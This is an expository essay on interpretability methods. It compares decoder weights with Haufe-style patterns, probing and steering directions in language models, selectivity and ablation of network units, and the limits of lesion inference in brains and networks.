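Take any linear decoder with output $\hat s = w\cdot x$, where every channel has mean zero. Now describe the recording in the opposite direction, as something the decoded signal helps to produce:

$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon.$$

Here $a$ is the pattern and $\varepsilon$ is everything in the recording that is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. The covariance of the right-hand side with $\hat s$ is $a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. The covariance of the left-hand side with $\hat s$ is $\Sigma_x w$, because $\hat s$ is itself a weighted sum of the channels. Therefore

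$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

Each entry of the pattern is one channel's covariance with the decoder's output, divided by the output's variance. For a decoder with several outputs, whose weights form the columns of a matrix $W$, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, provided that no output is a weighted sum of the others.

The algebra works for any linear decoder, but interpreting $a$ as the location of the true signal requires further assumptions. The signal must enter the channels linearly, and the real noise must be uncorrelated with it. The decoder must also recover the signal well, because any noise left in $\hat s$ will make noisy channels show up in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking accuracy on new data before interpreting a pattern. The weights themselves reliably show where the signal lies only if the channels are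 uncorrelated and have equal variance, and channels in brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

Many researchers hope that regularisation, which penalises large weights during fitting, will make weights easier to interpret. Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, a weak signal and a strong disturbance that partly overlapped it. The weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many of them to zero, raised this to 0.65, and penalising the length of the weight vector raised it to 0.76. After the correction, all three classifiers gave patterns that had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with the true one.

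But measuring each channel's covariance with the condition separately worked just as well. For some standard decoders, including ordinary least squares, the two procedures are mathematically equivalent. Combining channels improves prediction, but in these cases it adds no information about where the signal lies.

Haufe and colleagues also found this difference in real recordings. They extracted five rhythms from the scalp electrodes of a resting volunteer and tested how well a single source inside the brain could account for each rhythm's pattern or weights. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights. Neuroscientists still use the correction, for example in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends it for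 interpretation but warns against using the corrected model to predict responses to new stimuli, because it is not guaranteed to predict them well.

### Neurons as decoders

A unit in an artificial network also computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the same question applies to it. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, start from the two-channel case and point out that the direction of the weights depends largely on the noise. Suppose the second channel also picks up half the signal, so that $x_2 = s/2 + n$. The decoder becomes $2x_1 - 2x_2$, and its weights still point along $(1,-1)$ even though the signal now lies in both channels. But if the noise enters the channels in different proportions, the weights must change direction to cancel it.

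Several popular methods for visualising what a unit detects were based on the assumption that the signal varies along the unit's weights. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They estimated the part of a unit's input that carried its output, subtracted it, and measured how well a linear readout could recover the output from the rest. A good estimate should leave little to recover. The weights gave reasonably good estimates in the first layer, but in higher layers they were not much better than random directions. Patterns computed from covariances gave much better estimates in every layer.

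They then built two methods on these patterns. PatternNet traces a unit's activity back to the image using patterns instead of weights. PatternAttribution uses the product of the weights and patterns to estimate how much each pixel contributed to that activity.

Haufe's formula had to be changed before it worked well on VGG-16. In a second test, Kindermans and colleagues blanked out patches of an image, starting with those a method had ranked as most important, and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its answer fell. The plain linear pattern did poorly. The method that did clearly best used two patterns per unit, one for inputs that activate the unit and one for inputs that don't. VGG-16's units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so they only need to cancel the noise that accompanies positive sums, and a single pattern for all inputs doesn't account for this.

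### The classifier's direction and the difference of averages

For a variable with two values, the pattern takes a familiar form. Haufe and colleagues show that correcting the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, gives the difference between the two class averages, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. The test-awareness direction of Heidari and colleagues is a difference of this kind, so it is already a pattern and needs no correction. The classifier's own direction is

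$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within a class. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds the same direction if both classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape and there is enough data.

The classifier's direction matches $\Delta\mu$ when variation along $\Delta\mu$ within a class is uncorrelated with variation perpendicular to it. When the two are correlated, the classifier can use one to cancel the other, as it did with $x_2$, and its direction then differs from $\Delta\mu$.

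How far a decoder's direction turns away from the difference of averages depends on the model and the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the direction from logistic regression with the difference of averages in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. The paper attributes the divergence to this overlap, but overlap can't be the whole explanation. If each class forms a perfectly round cloud of points, both methods give the same direction however much the clouds overlap.

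*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied the correction to concept activation vectors, directions in an image network that stand for human concepts such as "band-aid". Researchers usually take these vectors from a classifier's weights. Pahde and colleagues instead fitted the activations to the concept label, which for a yes-or-no label again gives the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

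The researchers added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and used the resulting change in activations as a reference direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept was closer to this reference than the classifier's direction was, although the classifier separated the images better. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of averages, because averaging the changes over many image pairs also gives a difference of averages. But this average change is what a researcher wants to find when studying how a concept moves the activations.

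The choice of direction also mattered when correcting networks. Pahde and colleagues had trained networks that used the timestamp as a shortcut for diagnosing melanoma, then retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp direction. In VGG-16, the share of the prediction that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% when they used the difference of averages, but only to between 54% and 60% when they used four kinds of classifier direction. In the other two networks, the choice made a difference of at most three percentage points. Pahde and colleagues still consider classifier weights the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present.

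### Detecting and steering in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both uses in three language models. Instead of comparing only two directions, they built a continuous family,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that makes heavy use of the covariance to cancel noise, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of averages. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

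For each direction, they measured how well it detected true answers or positive reviews, and how much steering along it changed the model's preference for true answers or positive words. Stronger steering has larger effects of every kind, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of averages, for both concepts in all three models. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a fraction of the effect of the difference of averages. The original experiment used somewhat different texts for the probe and the steering, so Sadeghi and Becker repeated it with matching texts.

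| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In most cases, a nearly optimal probe was a poor steering direction. Truthfulness in Gemma was an exception because the difference of averages lost about two thirds of its effect when the texts changed; the probe direction steered no better than before. With the original texts, a direction between the two extremes steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but with matching texts this advantage remained only in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, so the results may not apply exactly to trained probes. They also measured shifts in preference,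 which do not necessarily change the answer a model gives.

The two-channel case suggests why the pattern and the weights have different roles. Adding the pattern $(1,0)$ to the channels raises $s$ by one and leaves $n$ unchanged. Adding the weights $(1,-1)$ raises $s$ by two but also lowers $n$ by one, which may disturb anything else that depends on $n$.

But the formula doesn't guarantee that the pattern steers better than the weights. If the next layer computes $x_1 - x_2$, a push along the weights changes the result about 1.4 times as much as a push of the same length along the pattern. The best direction therefore depends on what later layers compute and how much disturbance the experimenter accepts.

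### What the pattern leaves open

The pattern includes everything that varies with the decoded variable. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate two brain processes that are active at the same times. In a language model, if most test prompts in a dataset are multiple-choice questions, the difference of averages will combine "being tested" with "multiple choice", and no calculation on that dataset will fully separate them.

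Even a pattern for exactly the right variable doesn't show which units the network uses. In the earlier network with two copies of the input, $h_1 = h_2 = x$ and $y = h_1$. If $x$ has variance one, a decoder that reads only $h_2$ has weights $(0,1)$ and pattern $(1,1)$, and a decoder that reads only $h_1$ has the same pattern. The pattern correctly shows that both units vary with $x$, but only $h_1$ affects the output.

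A part can also matter without appearing in the pattern. Suppose a network computes its output as $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$. The pattern for $s$ is zero at $x_2$, but if an experimenter fixes $x_2$ at its average of zero, the output becomes $s + n$ and its correlation with $s$ falls from 1 to about 0.71. Haufe and colleagues introduce their problem with a surgeon who wants to know where to cut without damaging a brain function, and suggest that interpretable methods could in extreme cases answer that question. Here, someone relying on the pattern would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is safe to remove, although the network uses it to cancel noise.

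## What a neuron responds to and what it contributes

Researchers often study a neuron by recording what it responds to, but this may not reveal what it contributes. In the earlier examples, the unit $h_2$ copied the input but had no effect on the output, while the output depended on the channel $x_2$, which contained no signal. Since 2018, researchers have tested how often neurons' responses and contributions differ in trained networks, and their results at first seemed to conflict.

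### Tuning curves and top-activating examples

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's average firing rate depends on some property of the stimulus. To measure one in V1, an experimenter shows an animal lines at many angles, several times each, and counts how often the neuron fires. The curve is $f(s) = E[r \mid s]$, the average firing rate $r$ over all presentations at angle $s$. For many V1 neurons, it has a single peak, at an angle called the neuron's preferred orientation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe recording single neurons' responses as the standard first approach to studying the nervous system and say it has led to several Nobel Prizes.

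Categories such as faces and cars don't lie along a scale, so researchers often reduce a neuron's responses to a single number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted one such measure from neuroscience for artificial networks:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. If the averages are 3 and 1, the unit scores 0.5. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a thousand doesn't change the index, and neither does cutting the unit off from later layers, so the index alone can't show how much a unit contributes.

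Interpretability researchers more often start from the inputs. They run a large dataset through the network, collect the examples that activate a unit most strongly and look for what these have in common. A person or a language model then writes a label, such as "beds" or "legal language". The procedure also works for directions and sparse autoencoder features, and it requires no predefined list of classes.

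### From a response to a function

A unit that responds to X detects X for the system only if it meets three conditions. It must respond to X in general, not only on the inputs tested. It must respond because of X itself, and later parts of the system must use its activity as a sign of X.

Narrow test inputs can make a broad response look specific. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for any furry animal and 0 for everything else. If a test has ten classes and only dogs are furry, the unit's selectivity is 1 and it looks like a dog detector. If five of the ten classes are furry, its selectivity falls to 0.38, although the network hasn't changed.

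The same difficulty affects claims about face areas in the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) points out that an area counts as face-selective whether it responds only to faces or responds to everything but slightly more to faces. For a harder test, *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues, 2021) presents models that predict how strongly areas selective for faces, places and bodies will respond to a new image, and uses them to screen existing images and synthesise new ones. An image without a face that strongly excited the face area would count against the label, and this search is much more likely to find one than a test with a few dozen photographs.

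A unit may also respond to something that merely accompanies X. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A unit in such a network could respond to fingers even though all its top examples are photographs of fish. More photographs from the same source would only seem to confirm the wrong label, "fish". To tell which of the two the unit responds to, the experimenter needs photographs that show one without the other.

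Even a neuron that responds reliably to X itself may act before or after the step that detects X. If a monkey has learned to press a lever whenever it sees a face, the neurons that move its hand will fire for faces, but they carry out a decision that other neurons have already made. A neuron in the retina that responds to dark spots may respond more to faces than to plain walls because faces have eyes. Its signal helps the monkey detect faces, but also every other object that has dark spots. In a language model, a unit that is active on the word "New" might help to recognise place names, or it might make "York" more likely as the next word, and the examples that activate it most would look the same in both cases.

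### Information that no single neuron shows

A search for selective neurons can also miss information that is present. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Rigotti and colleagues (2013) on the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory. Two monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

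Many of the 237 recorded neurons responded to combinations of these variables. One fired when a particular object came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another fired mostly when either of two objects came second, but only in recall blocks and only after a certain first object. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It is nonlinear when the neuron's response can't be written as a sum of separate responses to the task and to each object.

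Rigotti and colleagues then removed the ordinary selectivity for one variable at a time. To remove selectivity for the task, they added noise to each neuron's responses so that its average firing rate was the same in recall and recognition, while the differences between individual conditions remained. Every neuron stayed in the analysis, although Hu and colleagues describe this as excluding the selective neurons. A decoder could still identify the task better than chance once the monkeys had objects to remember, and its accuracy rose as it used more neurons. The identities of the first and second objects also remained decodable after the same treatment.

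Two imaginary neurons show how this is possible:

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, object A | 1 | 1 |
| Recall, object B | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition, object A | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition, object B | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron's activity averages 0.5 in both tasks, so neither neuron is selective for the task. But their activities match during recall and differ during recognition, so together they identify the task perfectly. Even a linear decoder gets three of the four conditions right.

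The monkeys' errors suggest that such mixtures matter for behaviour. When the monkeys recalled a sequence wrongly, the objects were as decodable as on correct trials, but the nonlinear mixtures were weaker. The researchers didn't intervene on the neurons, so this is a correlation. A later study, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found only limited nonlinear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal and parietal areas it examined, so the strength of the effect may depend on the task. The decoding result still means that surveying each neuron's average preferences can miss information in the population.

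### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much an image network's performance depends on it. They used a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet collection. In the last two, a "unit" was a feature map, the output of one learned filter applied at every position in the image. They set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

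In the digit network, a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it had a rank correlation of only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that explain networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

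Part of the negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage may come from analyzing all layers together. Selectivity rose with depth and ablation did more damage in early layers, which would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at layers separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed no relationship. They note that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score on their selectivity index, but the results were similar when they used mutual information instead. They measured selectivity only for the classes the network had to name, and left open whether the same holds for simpler features such as edges or fur.

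Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

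Overall accuracy barely moves because it is the average over 365 classes of equal size. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by 0.06 points, and losing the ability to recognise one class altogether would lower it by at most 0.27 points. If selective units specialise in a few classes, they should have little effect on the average.

Across all the units tested in AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. But removing these units reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With only 200 test images per class, the largest drop among 365 classes will usually be above zero by chance alone, but losses of 23 or 50 points are too large to be chance.

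They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had a negligible effect. A class therefore depends much more on some units than on others, but because the researchers chose the units by their effects, this doesn't show that selectivity identifies the important ones. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found some units that mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some that hardly mattered.

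The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy but a better guide to its effect on particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos note, however, that the class damaged in Zhou and colleagues' study was not always the one for which the unit was selective.

David Bau, who worked on the reply, later led a larger study of interpretable units (Bau and colleagues, 2020). Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that a single unit can be the right thing to study, because manipulating units with recognisable meanings changed the networks' behaviour. The results for language are less consistent. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing other units. In another study, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether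 a review is positive, had unclear effects.

### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation can only test what happens when a network loses a unit that it had during training. Leavitt and Morcos asked instead whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. Training normally minimises a measure of error called the loss. They subtracted an extra term from it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

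where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity index of the units in all layers but the last. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at every setting.

Reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 on CIFAR-10 caused no loss of accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, changed accuracy by only about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all the networks, even when selectivity increased only slightly.

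Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. They searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity they could find. The penalty had lowered this upper limit too, so it had not just moved the same selectivity elsewhere.

These results are strong evidence that image networks can classify well without class-selective units. But a network trained under the penalty may have learned a different solution from one trained normally, so its success does not show that AlexNet's bed unit contributed nothing. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms are evidence that the unit did contribute. The penalty also applied only to selectivity for whole classes, so units could still respond to features that many classes share.

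### Labels that change with the dataset

Top-activating examples depend on the dataset they come from. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed human annotators the top examples for directions in BERT. The annotators saw a clear meaning in a direction's examples from one dataset and a very different meaning in its examples from another. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, and it arose with real sentences rather than artificial inputs.

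The effect is less surprising given how few inputs a labeller sees. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on each of 20 legal passages and 5 on each of 50,000 recipes. A labeller shown the top 20 examples would see only legal passages and label the unit "legal language", but recipes account for 99.9% of its total activation. In a dataset without legal passages, the label would be "recipes". Each label fits the examples behind it but describes only part of what the unit does.

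People can also find a theme where the network has none. Sharkey and colleagues report that even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, the examples that activate it most strongly often suggest a plausible meaning. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction as a meaningful unit. Labels for features found in networks with random weights raise the same worry.

### Recent evidence on units and learned features

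Dipani and Ratan Murty showed 35 trained image networks the standard pictures that neuroscientists use in brain imaging to locate areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories separately. All the networks contained selective units, and these kept their preferences on a second set of pictures.

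But the researchers found very different selective units when they used a different standard set of pictures. They also compared responses to 515 ordinary photographs. After correction for measurement noise, the average response of the face area typically correlated at 0.98 between one person and another. For face-selective units in the best network, the correlation with the human face area was 0.32 lower. The networks' face-selective units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and their body-selective units seemed to rely heavily on cues such as exposed skin. Labeling such a unit "bodies" would be partly right but would give wrong predictions for people in long sleeves.

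Dipani and Ratan Murty removed the selective units from a model that predicted brain responses from a network's activations. The predictions were almost as accurate without these units, and much worse when based on them alone. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's importance for a task, but the study did not test this, because the experiment did not measure how well the network recognised images.

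The features of sparse autoencoders are often easier to label than single units, but the labels come from the same kind of evidence, and the features depend on the autoencoder. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study showing that there is no unique way to break a network's activity into such features. They also cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different individual features, although the sets of directions the features covered were reproducible. A label therefore describes a feature of one particular decomposition, and retraining the autoencoder may not produce that feature again.

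A feature's effects can also differ greatly from what its label suggests. Nguyen and colleagues' Japanese-emoticon feature restored nearly as much exam accuracy as the best feature they found. But Sharkey and colleagues mention work in which editing a large language model according to the labels of learned features changed its behaviour predictably. Researchers therefore have to check, for each feature, whether its label predicts its effects.

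### Testing a label

A label from top-activating examples supports the modest claim that, in a particular dataset, the inputs that activate a unit most strongly share something the labeller recognised. The label is a useful starting point because it suggests what to test. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

To claim that the unit responds to X in general, a researcher should use the label to predict the unit's activations on new inputs, including some that activate it weakly or not at all. Some inputs should come from other datasets, and some should separate X from whatever usually accompanies it. The test should count both kinds of error, because a unit labelled "beds" may fail to respond to many beds and may also respond to sofas. Passing the test would justify the label as a description of what the unit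 responds to, but $h_2$ would pass as easily as $h_1$.

A claim about what a unit contributes requires evidence about the unit's effects. In a language model, researchers can get a first impression with the logit lens, which converts an activation vector into scores for possible next words. Applied to the unit active on "New", it might show whether the unit raises the score of "York". The logit lens measures only the unit's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers. To measure those, researchers have to state which outputs should change and which should not, then intervene on the unit. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit meets much of this standard, since the intervention damaged performance on scenes where beds matter and hardly changed the rest of the network's performance.

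One way to test whether a network uses a unit to detect X is to replace the unit with something that does only what the label describes. Sharkey and colleagues describe how Cammarata and colleagues studied units in an image network that seemed to detect curves, then replaced parts of the network with simple curve detectors built by hand. If the network still works after such a replacement, the description has captured what later layers need from the original. Few labels have been tested this rigorously, and most features would be hard to build by hand.

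## What removing a part shows in brains and in networks

Researchers can rarely build a replacement for a part of a brain or a large network, so they usually remove the part and see what goes wrong. Neurologists have reasoned from brain damage like this for more than a century, and interpretability researchers do the same when they ablate a unit. They usually make the lesion inference, which is that if behaviour B fails without part P, then P does B. They also often infer that if B survives without P, then P is not involved in B.

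Both conclusions go beyond the evidence, because the experiment only tests whether the remaining parts can produce B in the state the removal left them in. Whether B fails or survives, the result doesn't directly show what P was doing before it was removed.

### Gregory's radio

The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the problem around 1960 with a radio. Removing a resistor may make it howl, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the resistor is a howl suppressor. A resistor only limits current. Without it, other parts of the circuit run at the wrong level, and an amplifier may start to feed its own output back into its input. Removing any of several resistors in different places might produce the same howl. The howl alone doesn't reveal how the circuit works, though someone who already knows can explain it.

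The lesion inference also fails when P only provides a condition that B needs. A radio can't play music without a power supply, but the power supply doesn't decode the broadcast. Neuroscientists call this role permissive, as opposed to an instructive role, in which a part supplies information that shapes the behaviour.

A part can matter even when removing it seems to change little, because the test may be too coarse to show the effect. Removing the bed unit from AlexNet barely changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points. In brains, the removal may also be incomplete. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, notes that sparing part of the target area can preserve some of the behaviour. Silencing tissue beyond the area's border exaggerates the deficit. Ablation in an artificial network avoids both errors, because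 the experimenter chooses exactly which numbers to change.

### Double dissociation

If damage to area A impairs reading but not face recognition, A may contribute specifically to reading, or reading may be the harder task, which any damage of that size would impair first. Neuropsychologists rule out the second explanation by finding another area where damage impairs face recognition but spares reading. Together, the two results are called a double dissociation. Difficulty alone can't explain both, because reading would have to be harder than face recognition in one case and easier in the other. The two tasks must therefore depend on the brain in different ways.

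A double dissociation still doesn't show what either area does. Take a network with two outputs,

$$y_1 = a\,x,\qquad y_2 = b\,x^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are units that always output 1. Setting $a$ to zero abolishes $y_1$ and leaves $y_2$ intact, and setting $b$ to zero does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, but neither unit carries any information about $x$, and $b$ does not do the squaring. Both are permissive.

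### Redundant parts and shared credit

In the earlier network with the output $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, both units copy the input $x$. When $x$ is 1, removing either unit leaves the output at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. By the converse of the lesion inference, neither unit contributes to the output, although together they produce all of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, calls this overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same result, and argues that it is the main problem for ablation and other causal methods.

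The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members, gives a more sensible answer. The experimenter removes the units one at a time in every possible order, charges each loss to the unit removed at that moment, and averages over the orders:

| Order of removal | Loss when $h_1$ goes | Loss when $h_2$ goes |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$, then $h_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $h_2$, then $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
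| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each unit gets half the credit, and the credits add up to the whole output. But this division doesn't describe the mechanism. The Shapley values would be the same if the output were the average of the two units, $y = (h_1 + h_2)/2$. In that network, removing either unit would always lower the output by 1/2, whereas the first network works perfectly after losing one.

To tell them apart, the experimenter can compare the joint loss with the separate losses. Write $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the loss from removing each unit alone and $L_{12}$ for the loss from removing both. The interaction is

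$$I = L_{12} - L_1 - L_2.$$

The interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ for the maximum and $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$ for the average. Each unit's Shapley value is its separate loss plus half the interaction, so researchers can't tell from the Shapley value alone how much came from the separate loss and how much from the interaction. Calculating Shapley values also takes much more computation as the number of parts grows. Ten parts can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so researchers have to sample from them.

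Monkeys' eye movements are a biological example of redundancy. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, have separate connections to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesions and inactivation, monkeys that permanently lose one of the two have only transient deficits, while those that lose both have persistent ones. The match with the maximum isn't exact, because removing $h_1$ causes no deficit at all, whereas in the monkeys something had to adjust before the remaining structure could make up for the loss.

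### Effects on distant regions

Brain damage can disrupt areas outside the injury, an effect the neurologist Constantin von Monakow called diaschisis. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* defines it as a loss of activity in neurons that have suddenly lost their input from a damaged region. A patient may then fail at a task because an intact area has stopped working properly, and a researcher inferring function from the lesion would attribute that area's function to the damaged one.

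Silencing neurons in one area can also increase activity in another. Watkins de Jong (2023), in *Optogenetics reveals paradoxical network stabilizations in hippocampal CA1 and CA3*, reports using light to silence neurons in CA3, a part of the hippocampus. Inhibitory neurons in a later stage, CA1, fired more.

In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) tested how badly such effects mislead by simulating damage to a network based on the connections between the thalamus and the cortex. They calculated how activity fell elsewhere after each lesion, then applied the standard rules of inference to the results. Every type of inference they tried, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how often neurologists have been wrong about real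 patients. *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues, 2009) describes the disturbances caused by lesions as depending sensitively, and often unpredictably, on the lesion's site.

Sometimes a second lesion restores what the first one abolished. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats stopped turning towards objects on one side after he removed a large part of the visual cortex in the opposite hemisphere. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the side opposite the first lesion, the cats began turning towards those objects again. A researcher who inferred each part's function from the effect of removing it would conclude that the cortex makes the cat turn and that the colliculus stops it from turning.

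The usual explanation of the Sprague effect is that the two sides of the brain compete. Each colliculus receives excitation from the cortex on its own side and inhibition from the opposite side of the brain. The first lesion removed one colliculus's excitation, so the inhibition kept it silent, and the second lesion removed that inhibition. Later experiments traced at least part of the inhibition to fibres from another structure, the substantia nigra. A researcher who knew about the competition could therefore still have attributed the inhibition to the wrong structure.

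Young and his co-authors found that lesions can still be informative. They built a simple network that reproduced normal orienting, its loss after one lesion and its paradoxical return after a second. Because they had defined function precisely and knew the connections, they could use the effects of lesions to work out what each structure contributed to. They regard knowing the connections as necessary but not sufficient. In a companion paper on orienting, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell use models of this kind to show why single and double dissociations are unreliable. Interpretability researchers always know the connections, but their networks are vastly larger than the one Young and his co-authors built.

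### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied rats and zebra finches and found a problem with assuming that temporary inactivation is a cleaner test than a permanent lesion. Inactivation seems cleaner because neuroscientists can compare an animal with itself a few minutes later, before it has had time to relearn anything.

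The rats had learned to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, each with its own pattern of movement. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex severely disrupted the pattern, but rats with permanent lesions of the same area recovered it spontaneously. Similarly, silencing Nif, an area that sends signals to the song area HVC, degraded the finches' song, but finches with permanent damage to Nif recovered their song within days.

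Otchy and colleagues traced the finches' recovery to HVC. Losing the input from Nif disturbed HVC's activity, and the song recovered as that activity returned to normal. Nif therefore doesn't seem to be needed to generate the learned song, although HVC can't work properly just after losing that input. They did not trace the rats' recovery to a downstream area in the same way.

Neurocritic's *This Week in Neuroblunders* (2015) points out that the paper itself reports that some of the finches' earliest songs after the permanent lesions were severely degraded. So the important difference is the time between the intervention and the test.

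*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that recovery can mean either that the area was never directly involved or that another area has taken over. The recordings from HVC favour the first explanation for Nif. When monkeys recovered from the silencing of LIP even though its neurons stayed silent, it was more likely that another area had taken over. A permanent lesion is therefore no more conclusive than a temporary one. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, made a similar point in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015). He told Reardon that the brain operates on several timescales and that any one manipulation may show only part of the picture.

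Normal behaviour can also return before normal activity does. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports an experiment that permanently muted a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. The song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the original, even though some of HVC's activity was still abnormal.

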